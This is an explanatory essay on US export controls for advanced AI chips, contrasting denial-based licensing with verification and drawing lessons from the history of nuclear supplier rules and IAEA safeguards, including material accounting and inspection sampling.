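# From denial to verification in AI chip export controls: what nuclear safeguards teach

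## What is the difference between denying a technology and verifying its use?

An export control is a law that lets goods or technology leave a country, or change hands abroad, only on stated conditions. Governments have long applied such laws to weapons and to civilian goods with military uses. Since October 2022, the United States has also applied them to the chips that train and run advanced artificial intelligence (AI), chiefly to keep those chips out of China. The chip controls work mostly by denial, which means refusing to supply a technology to certain countries, buyers or uses. Suppliers of nuclear technology also refuse some customers, but they make most sales on the condition that the buyer admits international inspectors, who keep checking long after delivery that no material has gone into weapons. These inspections are a form of verification, which means checking whether a party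 keeps the rules by gathering evidence that doesn't depend on its word.

### How an export control works

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulates exports of dual-use items, which have both commercial and military applications. An example is a machine tool that can shape car parts or missile parts. BIS says relatively few of these exports need a license. Whether one does depends on the item, its destination, its user and its use.

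An exporter starts with the control list, which describes each kind of product by its technical characteristics and gives it a code. Advanced AI chips have the code 3A090. If the code, destination, buyer and intended use together trigger a license requirement, and no standing exception applies, the exporter must apply to BIS and wait for a decision. A license permits the export of a stated number of units of a specific product to a specific recipient for a specific purpose.

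The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes in advance how it will treat each type of application. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse an application unless the applicant gives them a reason not to. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application on its facts, with no default answer. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips of the class of Nvidia's H200, when bound for China, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year because companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default. A presumption of denial therefore also prevents sales by discouraging companies from applying. In return for the softer policy, applicants had to describe the buyer's security and its screening of remote users, and have an independent American laboratory test every shipment.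 BIS said it would routinely confirm what applicants certified, by whatever methods it saw fit. But the rule's only physical test takes place in the United States and measures how fast the chips are, not what happens to them afterward.

The controls also apply after the first sale. If a distributor in Singapore resells American chips to a customer in another country, that resale is a re-export and may need its own US license, even though neither party is American. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) quotes the phrase "The law follows the goods" from US government guidance, but the goods are harder to follow in practice. According to the paper, Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what a reseller does unless they had "knowledge" of a planned diversion, meaning a plan to move the chips to a forbidden place, holder or use. A seller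 who sees warning signs must ask questions and may not deliberately avoid learning the answers. But once a foreign company owns the chips, tracing them requires access to its records and perhaps its premises, and US officials may not get either without the host government's help.

End-use checks are the closest the system comes to verification. In these checks, US officials visit a foreign company that is about to receive an item (a pre-license check) or already has it (a post-shipment verification). The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes the procedure. A specialist searches shipping records, license files and intelligence reports for risky transactions and proposes a visit. BIS notifies the foreign government or the company, and an officer stationed abroad or a visiting agent arranges the date. The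 officer goes to the site, looks for the goods, collects evidence of how the company is using them and recommends one of three ratings. "Favorable" means the company is using the item as its license and US rules allow. "Unfavorable" means there are signs of misuse or diversion. "Unverified" means the officer could not finish the check, for instance because the company restricted access or nobody could determine where the item had gone.

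For fiscal years 2022 and 2023, the auditors counted 676 checks relating mainly to Russia and Belarus: 544 favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified, or about one in seven. The 80 percent favorable rate is weak evidence about exports in general, because officers visit only the shipments that specialists pick, and the specialists picked inconsistently. One specialist searched transactions 12 months old, another went back as far as five years, and none made a formal risk assessment. After a bad rating, staff are supposed to put the company on an internal watch list and either open an investigative lead or nominate the company to the Unverified List, a published list of parties that BIS could not vouch for. The auditors found that staff did not always do so.

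### Why chips, and how to measure them

In explaining the first chip controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) cited China's effort to modernize its armed forces, including its strategy of "military-civil fusion", under which civilian technology is meant to serve the military too. AI chips are highly dual-use. The same chip can train a model that reads medical scans or one that picks targets out of satellite images, and a customs officer inspecting the chip can't tell which it will be used for.

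Chips are also physical, which makes them easier to control than most of what goes into AI. In a University of Maryland study, *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies*, Gallagher, Rand and colleagues (2023) argue that a government may be able to control hardware at a chokepoint, a stage of the supply chain with few suppliers. They think efforts to deny access to a technology that is almost entirely software are likely to fail. Anyone can copy an algorithm, but very few firms can produce a leading AI chip. A handful of American companies, led by Nvidia, design most of these chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates most of what they design.

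Training a large model also takes thousands of chips, and purchases on that scale are harder to hide than a copied file. Compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI systems, is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have a fractional part. A chip of Nvidia's H100 or H200 class can perform about 10¹⁵ of these a second on 16-bit numbers, a precision common in training. Ten thousand such chips, running for 90 days at 40 percent of their peak speed, would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would take one chip almost 2,500 years at the same pace.

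US rules measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP). The annex to the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), a tariff proclamation, contains the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third, so it counts as two operations, which is why the formula includes a factor of 2. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers multiplied. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 300 × 16 = 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Weighting by bit length allows chips that do fewer, more precise operations to be compared with chips that do more, less precise ones. If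 a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts. An H200 has a TPP of roughly 16,000.

TPP measures a chip's speed, and an official can read it from the maker's data sheet. The number of FLOP a chip has performed depends on how long and how hard somebody ran it, so someone has to examine the chip or records of its work after the sale.

### One sale under each method

Suppose an American company wants to sell 10,000 H200-class chips, about 160 million TPP, to a data center in Malaysia whose local owner rents out computing power over the internet. The sale needs a license because in November 2026 BIS added Malaysia and four other countries to the roughly 40 for which such chips already needed one, by Legal 500's count in *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026).

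Officials who rely on denial alone ask nearly all their questions before the sale, such as who owns the buyer, who its customers are and whether Malaysia polices re-exports. They get the answers mostly from documents, then approve or refuse the sale. Refusal requires no inspections and no trust in the buyer, but it needlessly blocks a sale if the buyer was honest. After approval, officials have little left to do. The buyer may still need permission to resell the chips, but the government will learn of a breach only if a customs record, an informer or an intelligence report happens to reveal it. If 2,000 of the chips turn up in Shenzhen a year later, Washington can prosecute the people it can reach, blacklist the buyer and refuse the next order, but the chips will keep working.

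Before a sale under verification, the parties mainly agree on what inspectors will have to work with: a register of serial numbers, a plan of the racks, access to the building, and perhaps records of how much each customer rents. Inspectors begin checking after delivery and continue from then on. Avellar and Grunewald sort the checks by location (are the chips still where they are allowed to be?), user (are the people who hold or rent them who they claim to be?) and use (is anyone using the computing power for a prohibited purpose?). Of the methods they consider feasible within about a year, they rate three of the six for location as highly effective, and none of those for user or use above medium. If 2,000 chips leave Malaysia under this arrangement, an inspector's count may come up short, or the owner may refuse to let the inspector in. Officials can act on either, possibly while the other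 8,000 chips are still in place.

Avellar and Grunewald stress that their methods detect violations and do not enforce compliance on their own. BIS can fine a Malaysian company but may have trouble collecting the money. Such a company can hardly do without the next generation of chips, however. Denial therefore complements verification, because verification needs a penalty and a supplier can always withhold chips. This penalty hurts a buyer who wants to keep buying far more than one who already has enough or has found another seller.

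The American rule of November 2026 already partly regulates how chips are used after delivery. A foreign data center needs authorization before it gives companies headquartered in China, or certain other countries, access to more than 12 million TPP. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), this applies even to chips the data center installed earlier for another use. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100 or H200 chips, and reports that data centers already serving such companies have 90 days to obtain a license or face restrictions on future exports. The Malaysian buyer would reach the threshold by renting out about one chip in thirteen to such companies, and paperwork from before the sale cannot show whether it has done so.

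### What attestation is

An inspector who identifies servers by serial number is relying on labels that can be attached to replicas. In 2026 US prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the scheme involved showing inspectors non-working replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial numbers attached, in place of machines that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during the inspection.

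A working chip can supply better evidence of its identity through an attestation, which is a statement signed with a cryptographic key so that others can check it. The key is a pair of very large numbers. The manufacturer arranges for the private key to sit inside the chip, where in principle nobody can read it, and vouches for the public key, which anyone may have. To check the chip, a verifier sends it a new random number. The chip combines this number with a statement, such as its identity and the version of its built-in software, and uses the private key to compute a signature from the two. The verifier then tests the signature against the public key. The test fails if anyone has altered a single character of the statement. A recording of an old reply also fails, because the random number is different each time.

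A valid signature shows that whatever holds the key was switched on and signed the statement after the challenge was sent. It does not show where the chip was or whether the statement is true. If the owner types in "weather forecasting" and the chip signs it, the verifier learns only what the owner typed. A chip in a shipping crate cannot reply, and someone who extracted the private key could imitate the chip from anywhere. Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening chips by serial number first, then confirming with attestation by a powered-on chip, which seems sensible because attestation takes more time and equipment.

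### Access denial and cooperative management

Countries faced the choice between denying a technology and verifying its use long before AI, and their decision has usually depended on how they viewed the other side. Gallagher and colleagues sort past controls on dual-use technology into four approaches, three of which rely on denying access. One country can try to keep a technology to itself, as the United States did after 1945 with the knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons. Allies can share a technology among themselves and withhold it from their adversaries, as the Western countries did toward the Soviet bloc. Countries that have a technology, including some that are not allies, can also coordinate what they will withhold from the countries that seek it. The fourth approach, cooperative management, allows trade to continue on agreed terms. All the parties, including those under suspicion,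 agree on which uses are acceptable and accept safeguards or other kinds of openness so that the others can see whether they comply.

Gallagher and colleagues read the historical record as favoring cooperation over denial. Denial slowed determined countries but rarely stopped them, and it spurred some to develop the technology at home. Cooperative management of nuclear technology was weaker than some had wanted, but more stable and successful than denial of conventional military technology. The comparison needs some care because reactors and computers are different goods, and Gallagher and colleagues hold that success depends on the technology, how far it has spread and the politics of the time. Both superpowers wanted fewer nuclear-armed states, even among their own allies. It is much less clear what goal Washington and Beijing share for AI chips, since a main purpose of the American controls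 is to hold China back. In 2023 Gallagher and colleagues considered cooperative management the least plausible option for emerging technologies given geopolitics at the time, but added that it might be the only practical way to reduce the worst risks.

Verification can serve either access denial or cooperative management. An American end-use check serves access denial, because the United States writes the rule alone and a foreign company that refuses the visit risks losing its supplies. Inspection under a treaty serves cooperative management, because the states that host the inspectors have agreed to the rules. The Zangger Committee, a group of nuclear suppliers, combined the two approaches. Its members drew up a list of goods that they would sell only to countries that accepted inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency, whether or not those countries had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation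 Treaty.

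## How did inspection become a condition of nuclear supply?

When the Zangger Committee first met in 1971, nuclear suppliers had spent 25 years moving away from outright refusal to export. They took another two decades to agree on how much inspection a buyer must accept. They negotiated the rules one at a time, often after a buyer had found a way around the previous one.

### From secrecy to Atoms for Peace

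The United States began with denial. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* put nuclear material under government control and severely restricted what Americans could tell other countries, including Britain, whose scientists had helped build the wartime bomb. The law provided for sharing industrial know-how once someone devised "effective and enforceable safeguards" against destructive use, but nobody had yet. Secrecy didn't preserve the American monopoly, which ended when the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Britain followed in 1952. But both countries had learned a good deal from the wartime project, the Soviets through spies, so their tests are weak evidence of how a country starting from nothing would have fared.

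In a December 1953 speech to the United Nations, President Eisenhower proposed what became known as Atoms for Peace. Countries with nuclear material would give some of it to an international agency, which would distribute it for power, medicine and farming. Congress loosened the law the next year. The US government had made no effort to commercialize atomic energy before the speech, according to *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), a history of the suppliers' rules based largely on British archives. Afterward, Washington declassified information, and exports gradually began.

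The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957. It became an inspectorate but never the fuel bank that Eisenhower had described, because suppliers mostly sold directly to buyers. Its Statute gave it the job of running safeguards, which are the accounting, monitoring and inspections it uses to check that nobody diverts peaceful nuclear supplies to military use. Apart from projects that it supplied itself, it could inspect only where a government, or a seller and a buyer together, asked it to. A seller that wanted inspection therefore had to make it part of the deal.

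The IAEA wrote its first safeguards rules in 1961, extended them to large reactors in 1964 and revised them in 1965. The version in *The Agency's Safeguards System* (1968) is usually called INFCIRC/66, after its document number. These safeguards are tied to the items sold. If a country buys a reactor under INFCIRC/66, inspectors may check the reactor, its fuel, and the plutonium that forms in the fuel. If the country then builds a second reactor next door with its own uranium and engineers, the inspectors have no right to enter it.

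### Article III.2 and the trigger list

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT) of 1968 made inspection a legal duty, where previously it had been left to each contract. The treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a device before 1967. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and, under Article III.1, accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities, wherever the material came from. In return, Article IV affirms the right to civilian nuclear energy and commits members to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge.

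Article III.2 bars members from supplying nuclear material to any non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material comes under safeguards. The same rule covers equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce such material. It applies even when the buyer has never signed the treaty.

The article left two things open: which equipment counted, and how much of a non-member's nuclear activity inspectors had to cover. The Zangger Committee, then 15 countries led by a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, settled both between 1971 and 1974. One aim, according to its paper for the treaty's latest review conference, Zangger Committee (2026), was fair commercial competition, since no seller wanted to lose an order to a rival that asked for less inspection. The committee's list covered reactors, enrichment plants, fuel factories and similar goods, and became known as the "trigger list"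 because exporting any of them triggered a demand for safeguards. A buyer outside the treaty had to promise not to divert the nuclear material to explosives, accept IAEA safeguards on the goods it bought and on the material it processed with them, and re-export only to countries that also accepted safeguards.

This reading was lenient toward countries outside the treaty. They could buy the same reactors as signatories but had to open only those reactors to inspection, while signatories had to open all their peaceful nuclear material. The committee's decisions were also informal, and each member enforced them through its own export law. France, a major supplier, had stayed out of the treaty and would not accept rules tied to it.

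### India and the promise of peaceful use

In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, later named CIRUS, and the United States sold the heavy water that allowed it to run on natural uranium. India promised to use both for peaceful purposes only. As Stewart notes, the reactor came without safeguards, partly because the two governments made the deal before the IAEA existed. India then built its own reprocessing plant to extract plutonium from used fuel. It used plutonium from CIRUS in a device that it exploded under the Rajasthan desert on May 18, 1974.

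India called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion, a claim that was more plausible then than it sounds now. American and Soviet engineers had studied using nuclear blasts to dig canals and release natural gas, and Article V of the NPT promises members a share in the benefits of such explosions. Canada had warned India in 1971 that it would regard any explosion as a breach, and it ended its nuclear cooperation after the test. But the original promise had not explicitly ruled out explosions, and no inspector had been tracking the plutonium.

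That July, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and his planning staff discussed calling the suppliers together. They needed a new forum because France would not work through the Zangger Committee. The United States invited Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union and West Germany to confidential talks in London, which became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Stewart finds that none of the seven objected to attaching safeguards to exports. They disagreed over whether a buyer should have to accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities, a standard called full-scope safeguards. In September 1975, British officials believed that four of the seven supported this standard and that two more would accept it if France did.

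France refused because it considered the NPT discriminatory and didn't want a nuclear version of CoCom, the committee through which Western countries coordinated their embargo on the Soviet bloc. The British explored a weaker rule they called "contamination," which would extend safeguards to any plant that safeguarded material passed through. The group adopted neither rule.

The suppliers' guidelines, made public in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines* (1978), closed much of the gap that India had used. Buyers now had to explicitly rule out any nuclear explosive device, whatever its purpose. Listed goods had to be under IAEA safeguards, as did copies of the most sensitive plants. For example, a buyer of an enrichment plant had to accept inspection of any similar plant it built during an agreed period. A later edition, the IAEA's *Communication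 Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines* (1992), set that period at 20 years or more. During that time, suppliers would presume that the second plant used the imported technology, and the buyer could not argue otherwise.

The Soviet Union, Poland, Czechoslovakia and East Germany sent additional letters in favor of full-scope safeguards. The United States was closer to their position than to France's.

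### Tarapur and the full-scope rule

In 1978 Congress imposed the full-scope rule on American exports alone. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act required non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities before they could receive American reactors or fuel, and it gave existing customers about two years to comply.

The law was hard to apply to India. General Electric had built two power reactors at Tarapur, north of Mumbai, under a 1963 agreement in which the United States promised to supply enriched uranium for 30 years. India was complying with the safeguards it had accepted on the station, but it refused to open the rest of its nuclear program to inspection, arguing that the United States could not rewrite a contract fifteen years after signing it. Supporters of cutting off the fuel replied that the law would mean little if the U.S. government waived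 it for the country whose nuclear test had prompted it.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to license two fuel shipments to India in 1980. President Carter overrode it, the House of Representatives voted to stop him, and the Senate let the shipments go by 48 votes to 46. Carter's side worried that a stricter condition could lose inspectors the access they already had. India maintained that if the United States stopped supplying fuel, India's own obligations would lapse as well, including those covering the used fuel already at Tarapur, which contained plutonium. In 1982 the two governments agreed that France would supply the fuel and the safeguards would stay. The compromise protected the inspections, but it also meant that a buyer could reject the American condition and still get fuel from another supplier.

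The suppliers adopted a common rule only after the Gulf War, when inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret weapons program. The group had not met for 14 years. France was now ready to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which removed the main obstacle. Under the group's *Statement on Full-Scope Safeguards* (1992), members would sell trigger-list goods to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if it had a safeguards agreement in force covering all nuclear material in its current and future peaceful activities. The rule exempted contracts already signed and supplies essential to the safe operation of existing plants. Russia later used the safety exception to send fuel to Tarapur, over the objections of most other members.

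In Warsaw the members also agreed to control some 65 dual-use items, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group (1992). They had discussed such goods in the 1970s without reaching agreement. They began notifying one another when they refused a dual-use sale, and promised not to approve a similar sale without first consulting the government that had refused. This made it harder for a buyer refused by one country to buy from another.

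### The exemption for India

The 1992 rule shut India out of most nuclear trade, and India tested weapons again in 1998. In 2005 the Bush administration decided to reopen that trade. The United States drafted an exemption for India, and the group adopted it by consensus on September 6, 2008.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Text of the India-related waiver* (2008) allows members to sell India trigger-list goods for civilian facilities under safeguards, without requiring safeguards on its other facilities. The members noted that, in return, India had committed to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, place the civilian ones under inspection, continue its moratorium on testing, and align its export controls with the group's. They also agreed to tell one another about the sales they approved.

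India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh (2008), welcomed the end of the "technology denial regime". The Arms Control Association, in its *Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2008), called the decision "a nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions". Critics objected that other countries had given up nuclear weapons to get the trade that India would now get while keeping its own. They also feared that imported fuel for power reactors would free India's own scarce uranium for bombs. Supporters answered that refusing to sell had not kept India from building weapons, and that the deal would at least put more of its reactors under inspection. India planned to place 14 of its 22 power reactors, existing or under construction, under safeguards.

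Both sides had a point. Inspectors gained access to plants they had never been able to enter. But the IAEA's *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2009) follows the INFCIRC/66 model, so for India the suppliers went back to the partial coverage they had spent 18 years trying to end. Inspectors can check whether material leaves the civilian side for the military one, but they cannot limit what the military side makes from its own material. The CIRUS reactor remained outside safeguards until India shut it down in 2010.

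India now wants to join the group, whose members decide by consensus. In February 2026, the EurAsian Times' *China's "Nuclear Veto" Remains India's Greatest NSG Obstacle* described China as the main obstacle.

### What suppliers went on refusing

Inspection never fully replaced denial for enrichment and reprocessing, the two technologies that yield material for a bomb. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors typically need 3 to 5 percent and weapons around 90, but the same centrifuges can produce both. If used fuel is stolen from a power reactor, inspectors have some time to notice before anyone can extract its plutonium by reprocessing. But a country with an enrichment or reprocessing plant could expel the inspectors and have weapons material soon afterward, so even perfect inspection may give too little warning.

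The 1978 guidelines asked suppliers to "exercise restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants and to encourage multinational rather than national ownership. Any buyer of an enrichment plant had to agree not to enrich above 20 percent without the supplier's consent. India's 2008 exemption left the special restrictions on these sensitive exports in place, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group tightened them in 2011.

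The resulting criteria appear in the IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016). A buyer must belong to the NPT and comply fully with it, which excludes India. It must also have effective export controls and not be in serious breach of its safeguards agreement. Even to a buyer that qualifies, suppliers should sell established enrichment technology only in a form the buyer cannot copy, known in the industry as a "black box", and should withhold design and manufacturing know-how as far as practicable. India's government was not worried, according to Global Issues' *INDIA* (2011), because it trusted in the size of its market.

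Outside enrichment and reprocessing, suppliers seem to have seldom refused sales outright. In the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), the suppliers' group reports that its members have refused listed goods to few NPT parties, and that almost all their refusals concerned countries with nuclear programs outside safeguards. The group has an interest in appearing generous, and its account leaves out buyers who never applied because they expected a refusal. A presumption of denial discourages applications for chip sales in the same way.

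### Did the limits on supply work?

Pakistan is the best-documented failure. France backed out of selling it a reprocessing plant, but by then Pakistan was pursuing enrichment, using centrifuge designs that the engineer A.Q. Khan had taken from the European consortium URENCO. Instead of complete nuclear equipment, Pakistan mostly bought parts with ordinary industrial uses, which the trigger list did not cover. One such part was the inverter, which controls the speed of electric motors in elevators and many other machines. Some high-frequency inverters can also drive centrifuges.

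Stewart shows from the archives that British officials suspected as early as 1976 that Pakistan wanted inverters for enrichment. They moved to control inverter exports in 1978, then had to lobby other manufacturing countries one at a time. Some agreed, but slowly and unevenly. Pakistan had working centrifuges by 1978. Stewart blames much of the delay on the suppliers' group having stopped meeting, which seems right but incomplete. It is harder to tell whether earlier controls would have stopped Pakistan or only slowed it down.

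In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), the physicist R. Scott Kemp argued from the history of the centrifuge that supply controls could not have stopped a determined state. In the late 1950s Gernot Zippe, an Austrian who had worked on centrifuges as a Soviet captive, rebuilt a simple design at the University of Virginia with a small team. Kemp found that other countries also developed basic centrifuges with modest staffs and ordinary workshop tools, some without significant foreign help. These machines perform poorly by commercial standards but can enrich enough uranium for a weapon, and a small plant is easy to hide. If Kemp is right, the bomb has spread slowly mainly because few governments wanted it, and policy should concentrate on why governments want it.

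Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and Libya all sought foreign designs or parts, which seems to count against Kemp's argument. Libya bought centrifuge equipment from Khan's network and never got an enrichment plant working. Some of this is consistent with his argument, because a government may import a machine to save time even if its engineers could eventually build one. But a program that takes ten years instead of four gives other countries longer to find it and respond. A badly run team may also fail to build a design that a good one could. Jacques Hymans argued in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) that political interference and poor management ruined many later weapons programs.

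Statistical studies disagree about which exports are dangerous. Matthew Kroenig, in *Importing the Bomb* (2009), found that countries were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons if they had received sensitive assistance, meaning help with weapon design, weapons-grade material, or enrichment and reprocessing plants. Matthew Fuhrmann, in *Spreading Temptation* (2009), studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements and found that even ordinary cooperation made countries more likely to start weapons programs, particularly when they faced a security threat. His explanation is that trained people and working reactors make a program look cheaper. India fits Fuhrmann's account better than Kroenig's, because supplying a research reactor like CIRUS does not count as sensitive assistance.

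Kroenig's findings imply that suppliers can sell reactors fairly freely if they withhold enrichment and reprocessing technology, which is roughly what they have done. Fuhrmann's imply that the civilian trade itself carries a risk. The causation could also run in reverse, with governments that already want a bomb seeking out nuclear deals. Both studies include controls for this, but they can't fully rule it out because their data don't record governments' private intentions.

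Nicholas Miller reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). He found that countries with nuclear power programs were not significantly more likely to seek or obtain weapons than other countries. He argued that the programs add technical capacity but also draw foreign attention and make a country vulnerable to a cutoff of fuel and equipment. In 1975, for example, South Korea was planning to buy a reprocessing plant from France while relying on American financing and Canadian technology for its power reactors. The United States and Canada made clear that South Korea could lose both, and it gave up the plant in early 1976.

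## How do nuclear inspectors check that nothing has been diverted?

A few months before it gave up the French plant, South Korea opened all its nuclear material to inspection under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which the NPT requires of every member without nuclear weapons. These agreements follow the model in the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153. Unlike INFCIRC/66, INFCIRC/153 also covers reactors that a country designs and fuels itself.

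The model agreement aims only for "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" and deterrence through the risk of early detection. Inspectors audit a plant's books and check that the material listed is really there. They have no power to stop anyone from removing it, but if they can't confirm that it is there, the agency's board can take the matter to the United Nations.

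### What the government declares

The government first sets up its own accounting system, which gathers figures from every company and laboratory that holds nuclear material. Within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect, the government sends the IAEA an initial report of all the nuclear material the agreement covers. Full accounting begins once uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched, so it doesn't cover uranium in mines and ore mills.

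The government also supplies the design of each plant, including its layout, its capacity and how the operator measures material. Inspectors check the building against the drawings, because a pipe missing from them could carry plutonium past the tank where the operator measures it.

The IAEA then divides the plant into material balance areas. An area can be any space where somebody can measure all the nuclear material that enters, leaves and, when necessary, is inside. A reactor might be a single area, while a fuel factory might have separate areas for its storeroom and its production line. If one step in a process is commercially sensitive, the government can ask for a special area around that step alone. Inspectors then measure what enters and leaves the area without watching the step itself.

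Operators record material in batches. When a batch enters or leaves an area, the government must report the change within 30 days of the end of the month in which it happened, using standard codes. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) gives the example of BQ2F, which stands for complete, fresh fuel elements, made of an oxide, in shipping or storage containers. The IAEA compares the exports that one country reports with the imports that another reports, so a government that wants to pass off missing plutonium as an export needs a second government to confirm that it arrived. A government exporting more than a kilogram of plutonium must normally also notify the IAEA at least two weeks before the shipment is packed, so that inspectors can measure and seal it.

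### The yearly count

About once a year the operator takes a physical inventory, which means listing and measuring everything in each area. Inspectors come during the count or soon after it, and check a sample of the items on the operator's list. The figures go into one equation:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The first three terms give the amount that should be in the area according to the records, and the last is the amount the operator found. Receipts include any plutonium that forms inside a reactor, and shipments include waste and the uranium a reactor uses up.

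Suppose a factory that makes reactor fuel starts the year with 40,000 kg of uranium, receives 300,000 kg and ships 295,000 kg. It should have 45,000 kg left. If a count finds 44,700 kg, 300 kg is unaccounted for.

At a reactor, the difference between the recorded and physical inventories should be zero, because fuel comes in whole assemblies that anyone can count. A fuel factory handles uranium powder, which is harder to measure exactly. Some of it sticks to pipes and filters, scales drift, and the laboratory analyzes only a few grams from each drum. Even a factory that has diverted nothing will almost never get exactly zero, and in some years it will seem to have gained uranium.

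The IAEA therefore asks whether measurement error could explain the discrepancy. Its standard for a uranium fuel factory is a standard deviation of 0.3 percent, or 900 kg on 300,000 kg of uranium. If nobody has taken anything, about two-thirds of balances should fall within one standard deviation of zero, and about 95 percent within two, so a discrepancy of 300 kg is unremarkable.

### How much material, and how soon

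Whether an error of 900 kg matters depends on how much uranium a bomb takes. The IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear ...". This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium (at least 20 percent uranium-235), 25 kg of uranium-235. Both figures allow for losses in processing and manufacture. For example, the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, so a builder who lost a quarter of the metal during production would have to start with about 8 kg.

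For uranium enriched to less than 20 percent, a significant quantity rises to 75 kg of uranium-235, since the country would still have to enrich the uranium further and would lose some doing so. At 4 percent enrichment, 75 kg of uranium-235 is contained in 1,875 kg of uranium. The standard deviation of the factory's material balance is about half of that total. If a significant quantity went missing, the balance would probably be far enough from zero for inspectors to look further.

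In *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed for Pure Fission Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that a skilled designer needs far less material than these figures suggest and that the IAEA should cut its thresholds about eightfold. They were surely right that good designers can use less. But a government building its first bomb may not have good designers, and a lower threshold would not make anyone's instruments more accurate.

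A country that diverts material must still turn it into metal bomb parts, and the IAEA calls the time this takes the conversion time. Its worst-case estimates assume that the country already has the plants it needs, has practiced with substitute materials, and has built and tested the rest of the bomb. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's rule that detection time should "correspond approximately" to conversion time. The IAEA's timeliness goals are round numbers based on this rule.

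| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials as oxides or other unirradiated compounds | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

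The goals for used fuel and low-enriched uranium fit the rule well, but the goal for separated plutonium does not, because a government with everything ready could have bomb parts in ten days, while inspectors might not be due back for a month. The same goal applies to highly enriched uranium, as the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran in July 2025, after military attacks on Iranian nuclear sites disrupted inspections.

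### How many items to check

Inspectors rarely have time to measure everything. Suppose an operator lists 1,000 cans in a store, each containing 2 kg of plutonium. Someone who wants to divert 8 kg has to empty at least four cans, and might refill them with something else. How many cans must inspectors check to have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of the four?

Let N be the number of cans, d the number of falsified ones and n the number that inspectors check. Inspectors choose at random, so each falsified can has a chance of 1 − n/N of escaping the sample. They miss the diversion only if all d cans escape. When d is small compared with N, the chances are nearly independent of one another, so they can be multiplied together. If β is the chance of missing all the falsified cans, then

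β ≈ (1 − n/N)^d

Taking the d-th root of both sides gives β^(1/d) = 1 − n/N, and solving for n gives the IAEA's rule:

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

In the example, N is 1,000, d is 8 ÷ 2 = 4, and β is 0.1. The fourth root of 0.1 is about 0.562, so inspectors need to check 438 cans after rounding up. An exact calculation, which accounts for inspectors never drawing the same can twice, gives a 9.9 percent chance of missing all four, so the approximation is slightly cautious.

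Checking 438 cans is a lot of work. The IAEA also uses lower targets for the chance of detection: 50 percent, for which 160 cans would be enough, and 20 percent, for which 55 would. Even a 20 percent chance may deter a government that has a great deal to lose.

The number of items inspectors must check depends heavily on how much each one holds. If each can held only 100 g, the diverter would have to empty 80 of them, and inspectors would have a 90 percent chance of detecting the diversion by checking 29.

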